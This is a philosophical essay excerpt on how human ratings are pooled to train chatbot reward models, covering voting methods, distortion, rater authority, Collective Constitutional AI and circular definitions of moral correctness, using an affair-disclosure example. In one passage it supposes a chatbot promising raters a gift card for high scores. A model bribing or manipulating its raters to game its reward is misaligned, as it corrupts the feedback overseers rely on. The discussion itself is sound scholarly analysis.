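Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model. This amounts to a different voting method, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the chatbot now favours telling the sister. The raters and their opinions haven't changed, and the raters probably never learn which method the developers used.

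Someone who wanted a fair compromise might pick B because it is nobody's last choice. Borda's method tends to favour options that most people can live with, though critics complain that it favours bland ones. But the raters haven't converged on B. The 55 still think A is better, and the only thing all hundred agree on is that B is better than C. Even if they were the convergence theorist's ideal panel, she couldn't call B the correct response based on their agreement.

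### Copies and shared features

The result also depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include. If we remove C (silence), A beats B by 55 to 45. B wins only when silence is an option, even though every rater thinks silence is worse than B.

This would be harder to accept if C were only a clumsier wording of B. The 45 who prefer B to A would also prefer C to A, everyone would prefer B to C, and the percentages would be the same as in the table. B would then win because the chatbot had happened to produce the same advice twice. Chatbots often do this, since they can phrase one piece of advice in many ways.

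Procaccia and co-authors, whose work the survey describes, proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. They proved that adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards. The proof assumes that small changes in wording make only small changes to raters' choices, so it doesn't cover a clumsy copy that everybody rejects. Somebody also has to specify when two responses count as close. Advice to tell the sister "gently" and advice to tell her "tonight" might be two versions of one answer or two different answers.

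Real reward models have a further problem because they can't score each response independently. A single function scores every response, so changing the score of one also changes the scores of others that share its features. Ge and co-authors studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the weights with the best overall fit can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Weights that order this pair correctly might fit too many other comparisons badly. The proof shows only that this can happen, and it may be rare in practice.

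### Votes and strength of feeling

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Suppose we could score each rater's satisfaction with A and B from 0 to 1. Perhaps the 55 who prefer A are nearly indifferent, at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, while the other 45 are at 0 for A and 1 for B. Average satisfaction is then 0.33 with A and 0.725 with B. If instead the 55 feel strongly and the 45 hardly care, A is far ahead. The vote is 55 to 45 in both cases, provided raters always choose the response they like better.

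Researchers call the resulting loss distortion. To measure it, they divide the highest average satisfaction any policy could have achieved by the average the chosen policy achieves. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio among all patterns of feeling that fit the observed choices. In the first case above, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.725/0.33, or about 2.2, so a method that chooses A on these votes has a distortion of at least that much.

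Gölz and co-authors, whose results Halpern and colleagues report, worked out the worst case when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. It depends on a number η (eta), which measures how sharply a rater's choices respond to differences in satisfaction. When η is high, raters almost always choose the response they prefer, whether the preference is slight or strong, so their choices reveal little about strength of feeling. If each rater makes only one comparison and η is large, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. A standard reward model has a worst case at least twice as bad if nothing stops the chatbot from always giving the top-scoring response.

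The method that does reach η/2 finds a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than using the single score. If one response beats every other, the method always chooses it, so in the sister's case it would pick A, whereas the Borda count picked B. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the method divides its choices among the three.

Developers could also collect more information from each rater. One comparison per rater isn't enough to recover how strongly different kinds of people feel, but two are enough under some conditions. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

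Low distortion is an advantage if the aim is to give people what they want. But strong feelings aren't evidence that someone is right, as slaveholders' feelings about slavery show. Even someone who cares only about satisfaction has to decide how to distribute it. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of the raters and 1 to the rest. The average is 2 in both cases, so the choice depends on whether equality matters. A developer can use voting theory to work out how each method handles her raters' disagreements, but to choose a method she also needs a view about what would be fair.

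### Preferring a response and judging it right

A rater can prefer a response without thinking its advice is right. She might believe the user should tell her sister and still prefer the response that advises silence, because the other one lectured. She might also enjoy a spiteful reply about the husband while thinking no decent adviser would write it.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers routinely confuse two kinds of judgment. A rater who says which response is more honest is applying one particular standard. If she says which response she prefers overall, she has weighed everything that matters to her, including things unrelated to honesty. Current methods pool both kinds of answer as though they were the same. Tan and colleagues also think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't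 the most basic thing to learn from. Even if a reward model predicts a pooled preference accurately, that preference may not match what is acceptable by any moral standard.

A developer who accepts some of this could ask raters "What should the user do?" instead of "Which response do you prefer?", and collect separate answers about tone. That would be an improvement, since the ratings would at least be about the right subject. But if 55 raters judged A best and 45 judged B best, she would still have to combine their judgments, and the Borda count works the same way on judgments as on preferences.

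Tan and colleagues want to replace the target. They argue that a system should meet the standards that go with its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good adviser, for example, might tell the user what her sister could gain and lose from knowing, ask whether the sister has ever said what she would want, and leave the decision to the user. The 55 and the 45 might both accept that as good advising, but they would be agreeing about what an adviser should do, not about whether the sister should know.

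### What researchers mean by "values"

The confusion between preferences and values seems to be widespread. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They searched for work that cited four influential papers on learning from human feedback, and kept the papers in which values were a central concern. According to the review, 79 per cent neither defined values nor described what they meant by them, and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values. In 91 per cent, the researchers didn't identify a specific group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters.

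These figures are less exact than they look. Two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. Corrected for chance, their average agreement score was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The choice of papers also affects the figures, because papers that cite the founding work on preference-based training are likely to use preferences, and the review doesn't cover anything from the past two years.

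A missing definition isn't always a fault. An engineer who claims only to have built a chatbot that people like better doesn't need a theory of value. Smart and colleagues quote one of their four starting papers, in which OpenAI researchers said they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. That claim is clear and modest, but describing the same kind of training as alignment with human values suggests that the ratings have a moral standing nobody has argued for.

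### Three jobs for raters

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgments, supplying evidence and exercising authority. He separates evidence about a fact from evidence about what the raters' community thinks. The standing of the ratings depends on the role, and each role calls for different raters and a different way of combining their verdicts.

| The raters' job | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their verdicts |
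|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgments | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' | One verdict per case; dissent is noise |
| Give evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with one another | One verdict per case is usually enough |
| Give evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't penalise disagreement | Keep the percentages |
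| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Don't penalise disagreement | Majority rule is a starting point, but needs a moral defence |

Of the original hundred raters, 70 favoured telling the sister. If their job was to extend the designers' judgments, the designers can overrule all 70. If they were giving evidence of their community's views, the finding is that about 70 per cent of its members favour telling her, and a reward model that records only a win for A loses most of that information. If they had authority, their vote settles what the chatbot will say, and a designer who thinks they chose badly still has a reason to follow their choice.

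A company can't coherently remove raters for disagreeing with its staff and then say that the public decided. Coyne worries that companies may use such claims to shift the blame for harmful outputs onto people who never had any real power. Treating raters' judgments as both evidence of what is right and a source of authority is more coherent. The philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts we have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are chosen at random.

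Coyne advises developers to choose the raters' role according to the kind of standard that applies to the question. Whether a chatbot has stated a drug dose correctly is a matter of fact, so the raters should know about drugs. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks. Where reasonable people continue to disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, raters can extend the designers' judgments or exercise authority, but their ratings can't be evidence of an independently correct answer.

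He acknowledges that this is in effect a metaethical question, which is awkward for a developer who hoped to train on pooled preferences without a theory of moral truth. To choose raters for questions like the sister's, the developer has to decide whether such questions have answers that don't depend on the raters.

Coyne recommends authority for some questions even where there is a fact. There is a fact about who won the 2020 American presidential election, but whether a chatbot should take a stand on it or decline to discuss it affects the whole public, so he thinks the public should have a say. A developer could put off her decision by treating moral advice the same way, letting a panel decide what the chatbot will say about affairs and leaving open whether the panel has found the right answer.

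### Can a representative panel have authority?

Being paid to compare chatbot responses does not give raters authority over strangers. Coyne thinks they could acquire it if they were a random or representative selection of the public and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. He compares such raters to a "mini-legislature".

Collective Constitutional AI comes closer to this than ordinary rating does. For the original Constitutional AI, Anthropic's staff wrote a list of principles, and a language model used the list to criticise and compare responses in place of human raters. In the collective version, about a thousand Americans helped choose the principles. Coyne thinks the project probably mixes authority with evidence.

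The participants have a better claim to speak for the public than Anthropic's staff. But a sample of Americans represents Americans at best, and people in many countries use chatbots. The sister may never have used one, and she has more at stake in the advice than anyone on the panel. Legislatures face the same difficulty when their laws affect foreigners. We usually accept that they still have some authority, but we think it is weaker over people who had no voice in choosing them.

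It is harder to show that Anthropic agreed to be bound by the participants' principles. If it could adopt the principles it liked and drop the others, the participants were advisers, even if it usually took their advice. A simple test is whether the company would train its main product on a principle its own staff thought mistaken. Someone must also merge similar proposals and settle the final wording, and these choices can greatly affect the result.

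The model that applies the principles also has a large influence. Suppose the public adopts one principle in favour of honesty and another in favour of respecting people's privacy. Both are relevant to the case of the sister, and they support different advice. The language model has to weigh them using patterns in the text it learned from, which no panel has approved. The participants therefore have some authority over the wording of the principles but very little over the advice. Ordinary raters have more control over particular cases, because they judge individual responses, but they have less control over the rules.

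Minorities also have reason to be wary. Majority rule seems fairest when people vote on many issues over time, because those who lose one vote can expect to win others, but a panel that meets once offers no later votes. Pattison quotes one proposal from the project that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. A representative panel will contain few members of any small community, so a proposal like that depends on other people's goodwill.

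Some developers therefore give certain groups extra weight. In "jury learning", which Gordon and co-authors introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a comment, and the user decides which groups make up the jury and in what proportions. Coyne counts this as a use of authority, but much of the power lies with whoever selects the jury.

A panel could still have some authority if a company published in advance how it would choose the members, promised to adopt their decisions within stated limits, and held new votes regularly. The panel would have less authority than an elected parliament, but more than the company's own staff have over people who never chose them.

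### Legitimate decisions that are wrong

Suppose a company recruits a representative panel, gives its members time to think, and promises to follow their vote. Everyone acts honestly, and the panel votes 60 to 40 that when parents suspect their teenage son is gay, the chatbot should help them search his phone to find out.

Most people who think this advice is wrong won't change their minds when they hear about the vote. They may accept that the company had no right to overrule the panel, or think some decisions are too harmful to follow, whoever makes them. Either way, they distinguish who may decide from what is right. We do the same with juries. If a jury acquits a guilty man after a fair trial, the court must release him even though he is guilty.

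Coyne's account of authority allows for this, but he also says the raters' discretion has limits. A panel that decides what counts as harmful must reach a reasonable view of harm, not of something else. A company could appeal to that limit to reject the vote about the teenager. But then the panel's vote isn't the only standard, and somebody other than the panel has to judge when the panel has exceeded its discretion.

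Sometimes a decision does seem to make something right. Before a country has a rule of the road, driving on the left is no better than driving on the right. Once it has chosen the left, driving on the right is wrong because other people are relying on the rule. Some choices about chatbots may be like this, such as whether to address users by their first names. A defender of the raters' authority might say that moral questions on which reasonable people disagree also have no answer until the panel decides.

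That is more plausible for what the company should do than for what the user should do. After a fair vote for disclosure, the company may well be right to release a chatbot that advises people to tell. But nobody is relying on the user to follow the panel, and the vote won't make the news hurt her sister any less. The representative panel's choice explains why the chatbot advised her to tell her sister, but it doesn't give her much reason to do it.

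## Whether the definition is circular

Even a company that had promised to follow its raters wouldn't count every rating. It would leave out ratings from someone who read only the first line of the prompt before approving of telling the sister, someone who mixed up the sister and the user, and someone who was bored and approved of everything. Someone who thinks that agreement makes a response correct will want to leave these ratings out too. She will say that only *appropriate* ratings count, and then she has to explain what makes a rating appropriate.

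The natural answer is that an appropriate rating gets the response right. That leaves her with two claims:

1. A response is morally correct if and only if the appropriate ratings approve it.
2. A rating is appropriate if and only if it approves a correct response or rejects an incorrect one.

In the example of the original hundred raters, we can count the 70 votes for telling the sister as approving that advice and the other 30 as rejecting it. If the advice is correct, then by the second claim the 70 ratings are the appropriate ones. All of them approve, so by the first claim the advice is correct. If the advice is incorrect, the appropriate ratings are the 30, all of which reject it, so by the first claim the advice is incorrect. The same votes fit either answer, and the two claims don't help us choose between them, because the theorist has used correctness to define correctness.

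### Choosing raters for their goodness

A convergence theorist avoids this circle by describing suitable raters (S) and conditions (C) without moral words. But a panel could meet her description and still want the chatbot to humiliate the sister. The obvious remedy is to require raters to be kind and fair as well as informed, which rules out that panel's verdict because none of its members is kind.

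But somebody has to choose the kind raters. Suppose an applicant says he would keep the affair from the sister because the news would break her heart. A recruiter who favours silence will think him kind, while one who believes the sister has a right to know may think him condescending or cowardly. Each recruiter will tend to pick a panel that agrees with her, and neither can defend her choice without taking a position on the case the panel is supposed to decide.

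The theorist could point out that "kind" and "correct" are different words, so she hasn't defined correctness in terms of itself. But she still needs an account of kindness. If kind people are those who are upset by other people's distress, she is again relying on a non-moral trait, and someone with that trait might approve of any lie that kept people cheerful. If kind people are those who respond correctly to distress, the definition is still circular, with one more step. She could also treat kindness as basic and leave it undefined, but then the advice is correct because it is kind, and the agreement of kind raters is only a sign of this.

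She might try to avoid these difficulties by asking for "raters who get it right, in whatever conditions that takes". That definition is bound to be true, but only because it assumes that there are facts for the raters to track, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sentence about perfect detectors of circles. A moral realist could accept it as readily as a convergence theorist could, so it doesn't support either view.

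### Wright's test for when opinion fixes the facts

The schema was modelled on Crispin Wright's basic equation. Wright wanted a way to tell when the best opinion settles the facts and when it only tracks them. His test, as set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins by rearranging the equation.

The reason for the rearrangement is a problem about chameleons. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. We can't judge its colour without turning on the light, but when we do, it turns green. If being red were a matter of what people would judge in good light, the chameleon would never have been red. Wright therefore puts the conditions first:

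*If conditions C obtain, then: x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.*

Moral questions can change in the same way. If raters need a month of reflection to decide whether the user should tell her sister, the sister may have found out by then. The new formula avoids this problem, but it has no implications for responses that no suitable rater has judged in C, and nearly all of a chatbot's responses are of this kind.

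Wright then imposes four conditions on the formula. The first is that we can know it a priori, meaning just by reflecting on the concept. The formula for colour meets this condition, because anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red to people with normal eyesight in good light. The formula for shape does not, because we needed experience to learn that tables which look square have roughly equal sides when we measure them.

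Moral ratings also seem to fail if C contains only traits such as being informed, being attentive and having no personal stake. Someone can fully understand "morally correct" and still wonder whether raters with those traits might all approve of something cruel. A convergence theorist could reply that people who fully understand numbers can doubt a theorem until they see the proof. That is a fair reply, but mathematicians can produce the proof, and the theorist would have to produce something comparable.

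Wright's second condition, substantiality, rules out describing the conditions for judging as "whatever it takes" to judge correctly. For colour, he specifies ordinary conditions, such as the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. He avoids the phrase "ideal conditions" because the ideal conditions for judging colour may just be those in which people judge it correctly. A developer who gives raters a full account of the marriage and a day to think has specified substantial conditions, but a theorist who refers to "ideal reflection" hasn't done so until she explains what it involves.

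The independence condition is that C must not assume any facts about the quality in question. Shape has trouble meeting this condition too. A square table looks like a trapezium from most angles, so an observer has to walk round it, and we have to add that the table keeps the same shape in the meantime. But that assumes the table has a shape before anyone has judged it. Wright suggests placing several observers around the table at once and accepting what most of them report, which is rather like using a panel of raters. This may solve the problem of independence, although measuring the table can still show that the panel was wrong.

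Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark by someone called Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge would consider Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, take account of everything morally relevant, and pay full attention. The judge must also be "morally-suitable", with the right principles or sentiments. But nobody could check this without already knowing something about which remarks are insensitive, so independence fails. Substantiality fails too, because it is hard to see how a judge with the right principles, all the facts and no lapse of attention could ever be wrong. The phrase "morally relevant" arguably has the same fault, since raters disagree partly about whether the sister's request to be left alone is relevant, and how much.

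The last condition, which Wright calls extremal, is that nothing else explains why the formula meets the other three. He needs this condition because of cases like pain. A person who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. We can know this by reflection, and it involves no suspicious conditions. Yet it holds because she is aware of her own pain in a way that leaves no room for mistakes, not because her judgment makes her leg hurt.

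Even if somebody found a non-moral description of raters that let us know in advance they would always be right about moral questions, we would still have to ask why they were right. Perhaps these raters are very good at noticing that the sister is basing her plans on a false belief and at working out what she would want, and those facts make it right to tell her. A convergence theorist would have to rule out that explanation.

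Wright met a similar difficulty with intentions. Someone who judges that she intends to go shopping normally does intend to, unless she is deceiving herself. People can deceive themselves in endlessly many ways, so a condition that excluded all of them would be another "whatever it takes" clause. Wright replaces that clause with a presumption that people aren't deceiving themselves, which we drop if their behaviour conflicts with what they say.

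A theorist might likewise presume that raters are morally suitable until she has evidence against them. This would be a sensible way to treat people, but it wouldn't restore independence. If a woman says she intends to go shopping and never leaves the house, we can notice the conflict without any view about what she ought to intend. But the evidence against a rater would be that he approves of cruelty or ignores unfairness, and we need some view about what is cruel or unfair to recognise that. Wright says that whether someone is qualified to judge is partly, and "irreducibly, a moral question".

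Wright doesn't conclude that rightness is like shape. An object's shape is connected to its size, position and solidity, and we can explain how human eyes came to detect it. He sees no prospect of a similar explanation for moral qualities. His test therefore counts against the claim that agreement constitutes correctness, but it does little to help the evidence theorist, who still has to explain how raters could detect a moral fact.

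### Fitting attitudes and a paid rater

Some philosophers think we can keep the word "appropriate" and still explain value by our responses. According to the fitting-attitude analysis, a thing is valuable because it is fitting to value it, and a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* places this analysis between two other views. One is G. E. Moore's view that goodness is basic and cannot be explained in other terms. The other, which includes David Lewis's theory, explains value entirely by how people would respond in conditions described without evaluative words.

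Applied to ratings, the fitting-attitude analysis implies that a response is good because it merits approval. The cruel panel's approval doesn't count because it was unfitting. McDowell and Wiggins also speak of merited responses, but they deny that a thing's value explains why it merits a response, or the reverse. They may therefore have to accept as a brute fact that admirable people are always the people who merit admiration, which the fitting-attitude theorist can explain.

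Many people suspect that she has the explanation backwards, and that a response merits approval because it is good. Part of her answer is that her theory is simpler. If being admirable explains why admiration is fitting, being lovable explains why love is fitting, and being shameful explains why shame is fitting, we need a separate basic quality for each attitude. She needs only the single relation of fittingness. Simplicity is an advantage in a theory, but it seems a weak reason to give up the more natural explanation when we are fairly confident of it.

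She also has to explain what "fitting" means. A popular proposal is that valuing something is fitting when there is sufficient reason to value it. McHugh and Way's *Fittingness First* describes the standard counterexample, in which a demon will destroy the world unless everyone values him. That seems an excellent reason to value him, but it doesn't make him good. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind.

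A rater could have such a reason too. Suppose a company pays her a ten-dollar bonus every time she approves a response from its new model. The model has drafted a message for the user that mocks her sister for not noticing the affair. The rater thinks the message is vile, but she needs the money and approves it. Her reason may be sufficient, yet the message is as vile as it was before. (The bonus is the problem here, and not the fact that she is paid at all, since a flat fee gives her no reason to prefer one verdict to another.)

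One way to save the proposal is to deny that the bonus is a reason for approving. If someone offered you money to have a headache, you would have a reason to want one, and perhaps to bring one on, but people don't have headaches *for* reasons. Similarly, the bonus might give the rater a reason to want to approve of the message, but no reason for the approval itself. McHugh and Way note that many philosophers find this implausible. Even if it is right, it doesn't help much with ratings, because a developer records a click, and money is an ordinary reason to click.

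The alternative is to distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. The easiest way is to define the right kind as reasons that also make the response good. This excludes the bonus, but it makes the definition circular because it uses goodness to explain goodness.

Philosophers have tried other ways to separate the right reasons for approval from the wrong ones. One proposal is that the right reasons are facts about the response, while the wrong ones are facts about the state of approving it, such as that it pays well. But the chatbot could end its advice by promising a gift card to any rater who gives it a high score. The promise is a fact about the response, so under this proposal it would be a right reason to approve, even though it doesn't make the advice any better. Another proposal is that the right reasons are those that bear on whether approval represents the response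 accurately. But if approving of a response means representing it as good, approval is accurate only when the response *is* good, which makes the definition circular again.

McHugh and Way recommend treating fittingness as basic within ethics and explaining reasons by it, rather than explaining fittingness by reasons. The bonus is then not a problem, because it doesn't make the message worthy of approval. Some philosophers object that they have no grasp of fittingness apart from the theories that use it. This objection may be exaggerated, since most people seem able to tell that a bribe has no bearing on whether advice is worthy of approval. But this ability is already part of moral understanding.

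A further difficulty is that an attitude can be fitting for one person and not for another. If your friend and a stranger are drowning and only one can be saved, it seems fitting for you to hope it is your friend, although your friend's rescue would be no better than the stranger's. Likewise, if the husband's mother were on the panel, it might be fitting for her to hope the user keeps quiet, but that wouldn't make silence the better advice. A developer can easily leave the mother out, but the theorist has to explain why her preference doesn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution to this problem of partiality has won wide acceptance.

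A developer can find out about bonuses and relatives without any theory of value. She will have more difficulty with a rater whose husband deceived her for years, and who favours telling the sister because she remembers what it was like to be the last to know. That memory may have biased the rater or taught her something the other raters have missed. To decide which, the developer has to consider whether the humiliation of being the last to know is a good reason to tell the sister, which is the question she wanted the raters to answer for her.

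### Three kinds of circularity

The charge of circularity can mean several things, and they are not equally serious. A *definition* is circular if the word it defines appears in the definition. The philosopher J. A. Burgess illustrates why this may be harmless with two definitions of a cow:

- Something is a cow if and only if King Charles *believes* that it is a cow.
- Something is a cow if and only if King Charles *knows* that it is a cow.

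We could define a cow as anything the king thinks is a cow, or as anything the king knows is a cow. Both use the word "cow" to define a cow. We could apply the first definition by asking the king, without examining the animal ourselves, but it is false because kings can mistake bulls for cows. The second is more accurate, but we can't confirm that the king knows an animal is a cow without first confirming that it is one. Lloyd Humberstone calls this stricter fault inferential circularity.

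The same difference exists between two definitions of a correct response. If a response is correct when raters *believe* that it is, a developer can apply the definition by asking them. Wright allows the definition to repeat the word "correct" because he wants to know how the judgment and the fact are related and isn't trying to define moral words in other terms. If a response is correct when raters *appropriately* believe that it is, and an appropriate belief is a true one, the developer has to know whether the response is correct before she can use their answers. The second definition allows for raters' mistakes, but she can use only the first, which makes them infallible.

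An *explanation* is circular if it uses each of two things to explain the other. This would happen if the ratings were appropriate because the response was correct, and the response was correct because it received approval in the appropriate ratings. Mutual support isn't absurd, since two playing cards can hold each other up, but it doesn't explain why the cards are standing there rather than somewhere else on the table.

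Explanations can be circular even when no single definition is. A company's guidelines might define a correct response as one that its expert raters approve, while its recruitment policy defines an expert as someone who approves correct responses. Someone who read only one of these documents wouldn't notice the problem.

A *training procedure* is circular if the labels determine which raters to trust and the trusted raters determine the labels. This needn't be a logical error, because the procedure runs in steps, each using the results of the one before, and it may settle after a few rounds. The Dawid–Skene model works like this, and it can be very accurate when the raters tend to be right. But the procedure may settle on different labels depending on where it starts.

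### Wiggins on elucidating a concept

Wiggins admits that his account is circular, but this doesn't trouble him because he isn't trying to reduce value to something else. His aim, in a passage that Rossi and Tappolet quote in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, is to "elucidate the concept of value by displaying its actual involvement with the sentiments". The child at the vet's gained this kind of understanding without being given a definition of cruelty.

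Rossi and Tappolet defend a circular account. They hold that someone is admirable if and only if admiration is appropriate, and that admiration is appropriate when it represents her accurately. They concede that this is a small circle, but think it is still worth stating because it shows how we learn about values. When we wonder whether something is shameful, we have nothing more basic to rely on than our capacity to feel shame.

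Their account of appropriateness is very close to the second of the two claims behind the charge of circularity, but they can accept that claim because they don't think our feelings make anything valuable. On their view, admiration is appropriate because the person really is admirable, whatever anyone feels. So the explanation goes in only one direction, even though the definition is circular. Someone who thinks agreement defines the correct response can't use this defence. If she says that ratings are appropriate because they are accurate, she accepts that the responses were correct before anyone rated them, which is the evidence view.

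In 2006 the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen formulated a fitting-attitude analysis that is openly circular. On their analysis, a thing has value if and only if there are reasons to respond to it in a certain way and those reasons exist because of the features that make it valuable. The bonus gives the rater a reason to approve the message, but it isn't among the features that would make a message good, so that reason doesn't count toward the message's value.

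Even sympathetic philosophers conceded that this version is circular in Humberstone's stricter sense, since it seems we must know that a thing is valuable before we can know what makes it valuable. A defence from 2024 denies this. A critic might see that a striking contrast of blue and orange in a clumsy abstract painting contributes towards beauty, even though the painting isn't beautiful. If "features that make it valuable" means features that contribute in this way, we can identify them before we decide whether the whole thing is valuable.

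An opponent could say that the painting must then be good in at least one respect. A defender can reply that a feature may count towards a thing's value without making it good in any respect. Creaminess contributes to a good soup, but it doesn't make a soup the cook has ruined, or a creamy puddle of mud, tasty in even one respect. Not everyone will share these intuitions. But even if the opponent is right about the soup, it seems possible to notice what counts in favour of a response before reaching a verdict on it.

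In the sister's case, a rater can see that candour counts in favour of telling the sister, and that respect for her wishes counts in favour of silence, while still undecided about what to advise. A developer could therefore ask raters which features of a response led them to approve it, and set aside approvals based on the font or the promise of a gift card. This procedure isn't circular, because the developer doesn't need to know which advice is correct to carry it out. She does, however, need to know which features count in favour of advice. If one developer's list includes family loyalty and another's doesn't, they will keep different ratings, and the definition won't help them decide whose list is better.

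### Understanding a concept and needing a target

Burgess distinguishes definitions that teach a word to a beginner from definitions that clarify it for people who already know how to use it. Suppose we define red things as those that look red to normal observers in normal light. This definition couldn't teach the word to someone blind from birth, but it may still be illuminating, because it makes clear that you need to have seen red to understand the word fully. Circular definitions of value may help in the same way, by reminding us that a person who had never admired anything or felt indignant would be missing something that no definition could supply.

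This is a good defence of Wiggins as a philosopher. He was writing for people who already made moral judgments and wanted to understand what they were doing. A reward model starts with no labels. Its developer has to decide whether it should score disclosure above silence, and she can't work that out from the fact that correct responses merit approval. She can provide labelled examples, just as we teach children colours by pointing at red things, but somebody has to label them first. When her raters disagree, she needs a way to choose between their labels, and both sides can sincerely claim that their own approval is the merited one.

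Modern chatbots complicate this contrast because they learn from a vast amount of writing before any rater sees their answers. If a developer instructed one to prefer responses that merit approval, it would probably do something sensible. The circular definition would then work as an instruction, much as "be reasonable" works between adults. But the chatbot would be drawing on standards absorbed from its training text. The instruction doesn't determine which side it should take when people have written persuasively on both sides of a question, such as whether to tell someone that her husband is unfaithful.

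Elucidation can still improve a developer's methods, since it may make her less inclined to treat the first hundred ratings as final. But she will have to use moral judgment at some point, and Wiggins never suggested otherwise.

### Five raters and one rule

Suppose a developer tries to use a circular rule in place of her own judgment. She has five raters mark a large set of responses as acceptable or unacceptable. All five agree on a share u of the responses. The rest are contested, and on these the same three raters always oppose the same two. For example, the three might think that people should always reveal an affair, and the two that they never should.

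The developer wants to count reliable raters for more, so she repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Give each rater a weight equal to the share of responses on which she matches the current labels.
2. Give each response the label with the greater total weight behind it.

This procedure is circular in the same way as the definition, because it identifies good raters by whether they match the correct labels and identifies correct labels by whether good raters support them.

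Suppose she starts by giving everyone equal weight. The three win every contested vote by 3 to 2, so they match every label and get a weight of 1 each. The other two match only the uncontested labels and get a weight of u each. In the next round, the three win by 3 to 2u. Since u can't be more than 1, they win every later round too.

Now suppose that she starts instead with gold labels, meaning answers that she or her colleagues have fixed in advance, and that these agree with the two on every contested response. The two have a weight of 1 each, and the three have a weight of u each. The contested vote is therefore

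2 for the two raters, against 3u for the three.

The gold labels stay the same if 3u is less than 2, that is, if u is below 2/3. When the raters agree on half the responses, the vote is 2 to 1.5, and the labels do not change however often she repeats the steps. When they agree on 80 per cent, the vote is 2 to 2.4, so the three raters' answers become the gold labels for all the contested responses. In the next round the three win by 3 to 1.6.

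At u = 0.5, therefore, two opposite sets of labels satisfy the same rule. In one, the three raters are perfectly reliable and the two are right half the time, and in the other their reliabilities are swapped. Whichever set the developer checks, she will find that the best raters support it. The rule gives her no reason to prefer one set to the other, and her final labels depend on the ones she started with.

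The value of u isn't a moral fact either. Suppose she began with 100 responses, 50 of them contested, and then added 150 easy ones about whether to help with torture or fraud, on which all five raters agree. This raises u from 0.5 to 0.8. The three then gain enough credit for opposing torture to overturn the gold labels about affairs, even though nobody has learned anything about affairs or changed their mind.

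A more moderate developer does no better. Suppose that, with u at 0.5, she sides with the two on 35 of the 50 contested responses when she writes her gold labels, and with the three on the other 15. The three then match 65 per cent of all the labels and the two match 85 per cent, so the three win the vote by 1.95 to 1.7 on all 50, including the 35 on which she thought they were wrong. To keep any of those labels, she would have had to side with the two on more than 40. The procedure can't reflect her view that which group is right depends on the case, because each contested response gets the same vote.

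She could prevent this by refusing to let the vote change her gold labels, but then the raters would have no say over those responses. Or she could have the five raters discuss the cases together. The two might point out that in some cases the sister had asked not to know, and the three might agree that those cases are different. That would be much closer to what McDowell and Wiggins have in mind, since the labels would change because of something about the cases. If the raters still disagreed after hearing one another's reasons, she would have two sets of labels, each endorsed by the raters who would count as reliable if that set were the gold labels. To choose between them, she would need a standard that didn't come from the raters' agreement.

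## The prior standards built into rating pipelines

Companies that pay people to rate chatbot responses already have standards of this kind. They word the question that raters answer, write guidelines for answering it, choose the raters, check them against gold labels, and decide which ratings to keep. Any of these steps can favour one answer about the sister before anyone measures whether the raters agree.

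### The question and the guidelines

Small changes in wording can change people's answers considerably, as Coyne notes. Suppose a rater is comparing the response that advises telling the sister with the one that advises silence. If the question is "Which best fits company policy?", she may choose silence because she assumes that a company would prefer not to get involved in people's marriages. If the question is which response most people would find offensive, she will think about her neighbours. If it is what the user should do, she will think about the sister. She could sincerely give a different answer to each question, and each time agree with everyone else who was given the same wording.

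OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how much guidelines can add. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the company's researchers hired about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When the contractors rated responses for training, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed the order because they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness.

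Suppose a user asks for help writing an anonymous note to frighten her sister's husband. A rater would probably rank a well-written threat above a refusal under the training guidelines and below it under the evaluation guidelines, without having changed her mind about threats. If a hundred raters followed their instructions, they would agree almost unanimously under each set of guidelines, but on opposite answers.

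The guidelines also left gaps that raters had to fill with their own moral views. The evaluation version defined harmlessness partly as "kindness, respect and consideration" and as not giving "bad real-world advice". It let raters prefer a slightly more harmful response if it was much more helpful, unless the request came from a high-stakes area such as therapy or legal advice. One rater might treat a question about an affair as therapy and another might not. The ratings therefore mix OpenAI's standard with the raters' own, and a single rating doesn't show how much came from each.

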